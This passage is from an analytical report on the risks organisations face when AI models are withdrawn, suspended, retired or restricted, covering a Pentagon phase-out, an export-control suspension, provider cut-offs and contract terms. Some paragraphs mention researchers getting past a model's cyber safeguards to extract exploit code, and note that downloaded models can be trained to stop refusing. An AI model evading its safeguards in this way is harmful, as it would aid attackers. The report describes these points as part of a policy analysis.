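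On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory, which runs the service's scientific research, formally notified its contractors of the removal of "all products and services provided by Anthropic". Contractors had to find and report every use of Anthropic in their systems by 1 August, then remove it by 1 September. The laboratory set its date four weeks before the department's to give itself time to process the paperwork and modify contracts.

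Much of the 180 days had passed by then. The Air Force had taken seven weeks to turn Davies's second memo into its own order, which was less than a page long. The laboratory's July notice followed seven weeks later. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the requirement from the notice had 23 days to find their uses of Claude and 54 days to remove them.

Contractors reported their use through an online form. Breaking Defense points out that filling it in accurately could be hard because software companies buy from and build on one another. For example, a contractor might pay for a program to search technical manuals, and the program's maker might send each question to Claude through a cloud host. The contractor would have no Anthropic account, API key or invoice. To find the connection, it would have to ask the maker, who might have to ask another supplier.

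A search of the contractor's own code would miss the connection, and so would firewall blocks like those at Homeland Security. The Pentagon was therefore relying partly on answers that contractors had no direct way to check. An expert quoted by Reuters saw the exemption for critical uses as an admission of this problem, since most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic entirely. The Pentagon has not published how many contractors reported using Claude, or whether it checked any of the reports.

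### When Claude left Maven

Public accounts disagree about how long Claude stayed in Maven, the most important system. Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago". People who spoke to the BBC said Claude was still in Maven shortly before the Pentagon's October statement. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar saw no operational impact.

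| Speaker | Account | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael, Pentagon | Maven moved months before September | Wrote the memo that justified the ban |
| The BBC's sources | Claude still in Maven shortly before October | Unknown, because they are anonymous |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir | Already replaced by 11 October, with no operational impact | Palantir supplies Maven and sells the ability to switch models |

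Sankar's statement is compatible with either date for the switch. Michael and the BBC's sources disagree, but both could be partly right, because Maven has many users and they did not all switch at the same time. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, reported that Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. The day before, Reuters had described Claude as still in use elsewhere in the military. Sankar also said that people who build applications on the platform choose their own models. Palantir might have made another model the default in early summer while some applications kept using Claude until September. On that reading, Michael was describing the main switch, and the BBC's sources were describing the last applications still using Claude.

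This is a guess, and Michael's word "all" counts against it. He had good reason to present the move as finished, because he had argued for the ban and the appeals court was still considering it when he spoke. He also did not say what his figure of 90% measured, which could be systems, users or requests. The BBC's sources are harder to assess because their identities are unknown, but their account fits the BBC's explanation that Claude's presence in several systems had delayed the exit.

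Sankar's claim of no operational impact also warrants caution. Palantir holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, and Sankar said in the same interview that the ability to choose and switch models was driving its commercial growth, so a difficult switch would have been bad publicity. Staff had reported lost time in March, though Sankar may have meant only that no military operation suffered. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a test comparing the new models with Claude on the same tasks.

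Michael went further and said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Speed helps someone working through intelligence reports, but it does not address the earlier complaint that Grok was inconsistent. Michael was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a product his department was phasing out, so the soldiers' preference may reflect a year's progress in AI as much as a difference between companies.

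A US official gave Vincent a much less positive account of the unclassified systems. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate, and most of the gap may have little to do with the model. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, could not be used to build agents and did not work inside the email inbox. A better model would not fix those problems, because the department would need to change the software around it.

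Michael conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. It now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can run on its own computers. But it has also come to depend more on Maven, the Palantir platform that holds them. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. The military can now change models more easily than it could in February, but leaving Palantir would mean replacing the prompts, workflows and data connections all at once.

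### A forecast of 12 to 18 months

In March, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took only about seven months from the designation.

The main reason is probably that Saunders was describing the bigger job of certifying a new system. Maven stayed in place, and Palantir changed the model inside it. Certifying a new system means checking everything, including who can log in and where the data goes, but much of that stays the same when an approved system gets a new model. The department already had a procedure for testing each new version of Claude, and it could test several rivals at once. Another contractor told Reuters that recertification could take "months", which was closer to the actual time.

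The department may also have relaxed its standards. Anthropic's clearance for classified projects took 18 months of vetting, so a company that started the same process in March could not have finished by October. The new providers must have had clearance already, begun earlier, worked through a cleared host or followed a shorter route. The department has not published enough about its approvals to show which. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked", which could mean that more people worked on the tests or that there were fewer tests. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil eight weeks late, which suggests that checks could still delay a launch, at least on the unclassified platform.

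Some work may have stopped rather than moved to another model. A count of completed removals could include agents that nobody rebuilt, because they no longer use Claude either. This probably happened to some of the smaller tools, since the March reports described developers who expected to lose agents and staff who had gone back to Excel. The department has not said how many workflows it rebuilt, how many it abandoned, or whether the tasks that went to Excel later returned to AI tools.

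## The sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude because the service kept running. In June 2026, customers of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lost access to them in a single evening after the Commerce Department issued an order under export-control law. This order went to Anthropic instead of its customers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these protections, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

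Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this minor, since every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Officials were more worried. One of them, quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, thought the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

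On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the time of receipt as 5:21 pm Eastern and announces that the company was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the government allowed 90 minutes, which would have meant a deadline of 6:51 pm. On either account, no customer had time to test a replacement.

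Mythos 5 came back first, when a second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, let Anthropic supply it to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. By then the public had been without Fable 5 for more than 18 days, after having access for a little over three.

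### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often sent such letters to US companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the key sentence, which required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

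In US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States is a "deemed export" to their home country, so a German engineer visiting California counted the same as one in Munich. Because the letter also covered every destination, it seems to have applied to Americans working abroad as well.

Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign nationals from everyone else. The key sent with each request identifies only an account, and one account may serve thousands of a company's employees as well as members of the public who use its products. Blocking requests from foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals inside the country. Licences would have had to cover every affected foreign national, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government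 Order*. Anthropic faced penalties if it failed to comply, so it switched the models off for everyone.

A future order might not affect all customers equally. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises customers to consider whether they need nationality controls of their own. If providers can check nationality, an order like Lutnick's could let American companies keep a model that their European competitors lose, or cut off some members of a multinational team because of their nationality.

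### Doubtful legal grounds that still worked

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require licences for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either ground covered a worldwide ban on using a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud, without receiving technology or source code, is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that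 power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a similar doubt about deemed exports, which require a "release" of technology. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's weights. According to the essay, the department will probably reply that rivals can copy a model through distillation, in which they send it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

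These doubts did not help customers in June, because Anthropic complied before negotiating. The department has not given up the method, either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Customers have almost no chance of hearing in advance about an order that one department can write in private.

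### Why a second host and a contract did not help

AWS told its customers on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". It said all other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were unaffected. *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), a record kept by the cloud incident tracker Pingoru, lists the notice at 9:26 pm Eastern time, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

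The notice was easy to overlook or misjudge. AWS filed it under its Northern Virginia region although it applied everywhere, so a customer that followed notices only for a European region might have missed it. Pingoru listed the event as a major incident, while IsDown, a similar service, rated it minor in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Both ratings were reasonable because the effect depended on which models a customer used, and one that used only Opus 4.8 lost nothing.

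A customer with accounts at both Anthropic and AWS lost access to the models through both, because Lutnick's licence requirement applied wherever the models ran. Fable 5 also became unavailable on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and Anthropic had to restore it on each cloud separately.

A contract could not have kept the models running either, because a provider cannot lawfully make an export that the government has forbidden, even to keep a promise to a customer. AWS's product page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives 9 June 2027 as the model's earliest end-of-life date. AWS may have added this date after the suspension, but it would not have prevented the suspension in June, because it limits only when a supplier may choose to retire a model.

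Contracts can still settle who pays for the disruption. A buyer could ask for a refund of prepaid fees, a pause in its spending commitment, or the right to cancel if a government order lasts longer than a few weeks. These terms would reduce the buyer's costs, but it would still need another way to do the work.

### What customers could fall back on

Opus 4.8 was the easiest substitute. Organisations could switch to it by changing the model name in each request and keep the same account, contract and security approval. A team that had moved an application to Fable 5 that week probably still had the prompts it used before the move.

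Returning to an older model did not always keep work going. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an article on a website about servers, describes a software-development workflow that was making good progress with Fable 5. It stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate. This is one user's impression and not a regression test, but it shows that the most exposed work was tasks only the newest model could do, which may include an organisation's newest projects.

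Mythos 5's users lost more because, according to Anthropic, it is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. Steptoe quotes an open letter in which security leaders complained that the order had taken the best models "away from defenders".

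The government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI released it more widely only in July. Customers could still use the older GPT-5.5, so a second American provider protected them against the order to Anthropic, but only partly against restrictions arising from the government's wider concern about powerful new models.

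Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 notified the user of each block and passed the request to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the returned model was more restrictive about coding and refused basic questions in biology. A developer who had tested an application in early June had good reason to repeat the tests in July, since some answers would now come from Opus 4.8.

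Cloud hosts restored access unevenly at first. The Japanese company Classmethod, which resells Claude, tried Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock on 1 July. In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), it reports that requests through the US route worked, while those through the global route returned errors. The model was now available in five regions instead of two, but no longer in Stockholm, one of the original two. A customer that had tied its software to Stockholm would probably have had to change its settings.

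### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government. Legion is American, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion told the court that it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that AI advances so quickly that a company can never make up the progress it loses during a suspension. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to building and operating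 its platform.

Legion's claim of existential harm is hard to accept. The company had access to Fable 5 for only three days, very little time to make a product depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Its competitors had also lost Fable 5, so Legion could fall behind only those getting better results from other models. Its complaint that the order had sidelined its engineers is more believable, since a small company can lose valuable time when a tool disappears mid-project. Better nationality checks at Anthropic would not have solved Legion's problem, because its Canadian developers were among the people the order was meant to exclude.

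The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the urgent reason for an injunction. The case appears to have no published ruling, so it did not establish whether a customer can successfully challenge such an order.

Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, got its models back by negotiating. Going to court might not have been faster. When it sued over the earlier federal ban, the injunction was due to take effect 24 days after it filed its complaint.

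### After a year of use, or without any Claude model

The suspension was a model withdrawal, and it came before most customers could have come to depend on the models. Some also had reasons to limit their use. Subscribers knew they would have to pay extra for Fable 5 after the first two weeks, and ServeTheHome restricted what it gave the model because of the data-retention terms. The episode is therefore weak evidence of the harm an organisation would suffer from losing a whole provider or a model it had used for years.

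The hypothetical insurer described earlier gives a rough idea of the difference. Moving its claims reader takes 10 working days, or 30 with a new supplier. Claims run late for twice as long as the move takes, and managers will tolerate late claims for up to 20 working days. The real suspension lasted 12 working days, from the evening of Friday 12 June to Wednesday 1 July.

| Situation | What the insurer does | Gap in working days | Claims late for |
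|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in use for three days | Returns to its previous Claude model and prompts | Less than 1 | Less than 2 |
| Fable 5 in use for a year, other Claude models available | Adapts its prompts to another Claude model | 10 | 20 |
| Every Claude model gone, then restored as in June | Starts reviewing a new supplier, but Claude returns first | 12 | 24 |
| Every Claude model gone for good | Moves to the new supplier | 30 | 60 |

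After a year of using the model, the insurer stays just within its limit only if its engineers start work on the first morning. If they had waited for Fable 5 to return, claims would have been late for 24 days. They could not have known this at the time, because Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". Starting on the replacement at once is safer, even though the work may prove unnecessary.

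After a year of use, the insurer might also be unable to switch back easily to the model that read the claims before Fable 5. Anthropic might have retired that model, and even if it had not, the insurer would probably have changed its forms and prompts. Keeping the old prompts and test cases working for the first month or two after an upgrade is an easy precaution, especially since officials in June were worried about the newest models.

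The figures for losing every Claude model may be too low. Anthropic's other customers would be looking for a replacement at the same time, and the usage limits on a new account might not cover the insurer's daily documents. The insurer's office software or coding agents might also have stopped working, and its engineers would have to repair those too.

The legal theory behind the order could also have covered Anthropic's other models. Customers access Opus 4.8 in the same way as Fable 5, and in Anthropic's tests it could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported. Customers who switched to Opus 4.8 kept their access because the department chose not to extend the order to that model.

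### What changed for buyers

Within days, commentators predicted that customers would change how they buy AI. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off". Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* suggested that the risk of regulation would give companies another reason to avoid long contracts and use several suppliers. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI (Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*).

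These predictions and worries do not measure how many buyers changed their contracts or added a supplier. Such changes would also be hard to attribute to the suspension because, according to Axios, companies were already wary of committing to one AI developer in case a competitor released a better model.

Law firms gave their clients similar advice. Steptoe recommended that nothing critical depend on a single model, and HSF Kramer told businesses to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans. The advice is sensible, but firms that are paid to review contracts have an interest in giving it. It is also not evidence that clients followed it.

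The changes on the provider's side are better documented. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to quickly report serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards). It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

If these measures work, officials will raise their objections before a release. Customers might then wait longer for a new model, as they did for GPT-5.6, but would be less likely to lose one they had started to use. That would suit most organisations, since nobody has built anything on an unreleased model. But early access prevents a recall only if the government and the developer can agree on what the tests mean. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had already given the government a preview before the June release, and the official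 who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause.

### Downloadable models as insurance

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre in Washington, told Axios that the government's power to cut off access was "a big advantage to open models". He meant open-weight models, which the developer cannot take back once an organisation has downloaded a copy.

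Export law may also restrict these models less. The Harvard essay mentions an exception for software that is already widely available, which seems to fit a model anyone can download better than one people use through an account. A government could still prevent a developer from publishing its next version, which would leave customers with a working model that gradually fell behind newer ones.

A downloaded copy does not protect against an order directed at the customer, like the one US agencies received in February. This matters particularly for Chinese models, which Axios expected to benefit from the suspension. If an American agency or contractor adopted one to protect itself from its own government's decisions, that government might later order it to remove the model. An organisation that runs its copy on rented computers still depends on the host.

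The main security objection is that nobody can recall a downloaded model from attackers either. Anthropic runs Fable 5's classifiers as separate systems alongside the model, so it could retrain one and apply it to every user within weeks of Amazon's report. The developer of a downloadable model cannot update other people's copies. Anyone with a copy can run it without classifiers or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

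How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit code in Anthropic's tests. It comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this result, because it made the order look pointless. But the result concerns one fairly simple vulnerability and does not suggest that Kimi could match Mythos 5, whose abilities had alarmed the government.

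Customers who run a model themselves take on risks. Even with the weights, they cannot predict how it will behave in every situation, and ordinary tests could miss a harmful behaviour that its developer had trained it to show only rarely. They must also secure the computers, control who can use the model and watch for misuse, work that a provider would otherwise do at least in part.

A downloaded model works as a backup only if the organisation prepares it in advance. The insurer would have to adapt its prompts to the model, run the regression test and complete the security review while Claude was still available. It could then switch in about a day, and claims would be late for about two days, though the downloaded model might misread more fields. The insurer would also have to pay every month to keep suitable computers ready. If it waited until an emergency to rent them, other customers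 who had lost access to Claude might be trying to rent the same ones.

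## Access restricted or ended by the provider

The government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a provider can also choose to end access, even for a single customer. In June 2025, Anthropic largely cut off the coding company Windsurf while Windsurf's competitors kept access to the same models.

### Windsurf's five days of notice

Windsurf makes a code editor that lets developers choose between models from several providers, including Claude, which Windsurf bought access to from Anthropic. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic gave Windsurf "less than a week of notice" before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf gave a more exact figure of less than five days, quoted in Briefly's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*.

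Windsurf could still get Claude from other hosts, but it could not buy enough capacity in five days to serve everyone. Paying users kept the Claude 3 models, with a warning that capacity might be short for a while. Free and trial users lost direct access, though they could still use Claude by entering a key from their own Anthropic account. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch.

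Anthropic had restricted only what it sold to Windsurf directly, so a second host helped Windsurf more than it helped Fable 5's users a year later. It would have helped more if Windsurf had reserved capacity with that host in advance.

Windsurf also lacked direct access to Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4, which its users could reach only with their own keys. The American Bazaar reports that one customer, the start-up founder Ronald Mannak, had moved to the rival editor Cursor because Claude 4 was easier to use there. One departure doesn't show how many others left, and Windsurf argued that its product had "never been limited to the model". But Mannak's reason for leaving suggests a difficulty for any company that resells models. Some users were paying for Claude in particular, even though Gemini might have been just as good for many tasks.

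The two companies' explanations are compatible. Windsurf said it had wanted to keep Claude and pay for the full capacity. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said Anthropic cut access mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which was probably real but does not explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access in particular.

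On 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, all of Windsurf's paying users received direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. By then OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had fallen through and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had agreed to buy it instead, so Anthropic's main objection no longer applied. Cognition did not say why users were given access.

### A rule about who owns the customer

Windsurf lost capacity because of who might soon own it. In September 2025 Anthropic made ownership a general ground for refusing service. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that the company extended its restrictions on countries such as China to businesses controlled by owners from those countries. According to RTÉ, the rule covers companies that such owners hold more than 50% of, directly or indirectly, "regardless of where they operate".

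Anthropic bars a software firm in Singapore from using Claude for any purpose if a Chinese group owns 51% of it, even if the firm's managers and customers are local. Getting access through an intermediary is unlikely to help, since The Decoder reports that the ban applies beyond Anthropic's direct customers. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the ban could affect.

Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies. Subsidiaries might also use Claude to build military applications, or to train rival models through distillation. The ownership rule is easy to apply compared with a rule about conduct, but it excludes many companies that have done nothing wrong. A conduct rule would spare them, though Anthropic would have trouble enforcing it because it can't see what a parent company does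 with a subsidiary's work.

A company that breaks a usage policy can change its behaviour and ask for its access back, but the Singapore firm would need a new owner first. A company could also lose access on the day it is sold to a Chinese buyer, so one negotiating such a sale should plan its exit from Claude as part of the deal. The Windsurf case suggests starting early, since Anthropic acted on reports of a purchase that had not closed.

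### Notice before a model retires

Most customers are far more likely to lose a model because its provider retires it. The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud promise on their retirement pages.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Exceptions | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude have their own schedules | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days |
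| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised versions and image models | As little as 2 weeks for previews; less for any model if safety or compliance requires it | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Google | None stated, but a model usually has a retirement date from its release | New access ends a month before that date | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: retirement postponed by more than 5 months |

Anthropic used to give more notice than its minimum. In June 2025, for example, it gave 189 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic also gives customers some earlier guidance by listing a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was 15 October 2026, so its users could now receive 60 days' notice at any time.

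OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. It does not explain why it gave only three months' notice. The State Department moved its chatbot, StateChat, to GPT-4.1 in March 2026. If StateChat still uses that model through a service that follows OpenAI's schedule, the department will have to replace the model again about ten months after the last change.

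On paper, Google lets customers plan furthest ahead. It released the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 May 2024 and retired it exactly a year later. But Google sometimes changes retirement dates. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), on 14 September the company postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which had been due 18 days later. Customers that had prepared properly had probably finished moving off the model by then.

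Google also offers aliases, model names that automatically point to the latest stable version. An alias keeps an application working when Google retires an old version, but it can switch the application to a new version before the customer has run a regression test.

The hypothetical insurer, which needs 42 days to change models within one provider, would have 18 days to spare under Anthropic's minimum notice and about seven weeks under OpenAI's three months. If it used a preview model with two weeks' notice, the old model would stop just as the engineers finished testing the new one, four weeks before staff finished their checks. These margins assume that someone reads the announcement on the first day and that the engineers have only one application to move.

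Other changes can happen at the same time. Anthropic's newer models reject custom values for "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. A team that had set it low to get consistent answers has to remove the setting and adjust the prompt instead. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, where customers could build and run tests of their applications, and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A team replacing GPT-4.1 might have had to move its tests and prompts elsewhere six weeks before the model shut down.

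Anthropic says it retires models to free computers for new ones. OpenAI, in an email quoted in another *Deprecation Notice*, posted on its own forum, cites better reliability and a simpler choice of models. Neither company presents retirement as technically unavoidable. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic preserves the weights of old models and hopes to make those models publicly available again.

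### Fable 5 and compulsory data retention

A provider can keep a model running but make it unusable for some customers by adding new terms. Many organisations that handle confidential material use "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no supplier will keep copies of their documents.

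When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its terms required the company to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The company explains in *Covered Models* that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask a series of questions that each look innocent, and a system can connect them only if they are stored.

The requirement applied on every host. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they chose a setting under which AWS kept data and shared it with the model's developer. On Anthropic's platform, customers with zero data retention got an error until an administrator turned on retention for a workspace, a separate area of the account. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes how to do this without affecting other workspaces, so a law firm could use Fable 5 for marketing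 and keep client files away from it.

No customer had to leave Anthropic immediately. The company did not change the retention rules for its older models, as AWS also told its customers, and it has not applied the new requirement to newer models outside the Fable and Mythos families, such as Claude Opus 5.5. A firm that refused retention lost access to the most capable models but could still use a recent one. It would have to leave only if Anthropic extended the requirement to all new models, and it would probably have a year or more before the last exempt model was retired.

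Customers complained, and in September Anthropic eased the rule but kept 30-day retention as the default. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the change. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic may withdraw this temporary exception, so a firm that relies on it should keep a model available that does not need it.

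### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are its standard contract with businesses, though a customer can negotiate different terms. OpenAI's equivalent is its Services Agreement. The table uses the May 2025 version, but ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer one in force since 1 January 2026, so some of the OpenAI details may have changed.

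| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the provider leave without a breach? | Yes, with 30 days' notice | Generally only by not renewing, with 30 days' notice |
| How long does a customer have to fix a breach? | 30 days | 30 days |
| When can the provider suspend service? | Security risk, breach, legal ban, a material rise in cost, or loss of a supplier it needs | Security emergency, breach or legal requirement |
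| Must it warn the customer before a suspension? | No, it promises only reasonable efforts to give notice | Normally it must try, but not where it needs to act sooner |

A customer can end its agreement with Anthropic at any time by giving notice. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, but can end the agreement immediately if it believes the law forbids it to serve the customer.

A provider's power to suspend access is a greater short-notice risk than its power to terminate the contract, because the 30 days to fix a breach offer little protection if the provider can switch off the service in the meantime. Under its terms, Anthropic can suspend access over a breach by a single user, so a shop with a chatbot on its website might lose the service because of what a visitor typed. Anthropic may also suspend access without any breach, if one of its own suppliers cuts it off or the cost of serving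 the customer rises materially.

The contracts may also permit a cut in capacity like Windsurf's. Anthropic provides its services "as available", without a warranty that they will be uninterrupted, so 30 days' notice of termination does not guarantee 30 days of full capacity. The terms governing Windsurf's purchases in 2025 are not public.

Google's terms are harder on customers in some respects and more generous in others. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud can suspend service if a customer does not resolve a policy violation within 24 hours. It also reports a change, detected in September 2026, that lets Google Cloud terminate immediately for a serious breach that the customer cannot put right. But in terms filed on a UK government marketplace, Google Cloud (2026) promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it offers a materially similar replacement. Google Cloud's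 *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* applies this policy to listed services on its AI platform. Google could probably argue that a newer Gemini model is a similar replacement, so the clause protects customers better against the closure of a whole service than against the retirement of one model.

None of these standard terms from Anthropic or OpenAI obliges the provider to help a departing customer move or to keep serving it during the move. EU law gives some customers stronger rights. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. For other claims, its terms exclude the cost of buying a substitute and generally limit damages to the previous 12 months' fees.

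Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer's right to use the service ended immediately on termination. OpenAI had to delete the customer's content within 30 days, but the customer had no right to export it during that period. Any unpaid minimum commitment also became due immediately, unless the customer had terminated because of OpenAI's breach. A customer that OpenAI removed could therefore have to pay both OpenAI and a replacement provider.

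Providers have good reasons for some of these powers. They should not have to wait 30 days to cut off a criminal who is using a stolen key to attack hospitals, and they cannot promise to continue a service that becomes illegal. The commercial reasons are more debatable. At an event in May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to 80-fold. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suggests that Anthropic's bans on some corporate accounts may have been a way to save capacity. This is speculation, but a provider that cannot serve everyone has to refuse some customers, and its standard terms leave most of the risk with them.

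Thirty days' notice would be just about enough for the insurer if Anthropic ended its contract. The insurer needs 42 days to bring a replacement from a new supplier into use, which leaves a gap of eight or nine working days. Claims would run late for up to 18 working days, within the limit of 20. Claims would run late for more than ten weeks if the insurer had only five days' notice, as Windsurf did.

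## Outages and switching automatically to a second provider

Windsurf had only five days to replace its lost capacity, but in an outage customers get no warning. Many companies plan to switch to a second provider if their first one fails. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services failed, so people who switched from one to another could find that it was down too.

### The morning of 3 September

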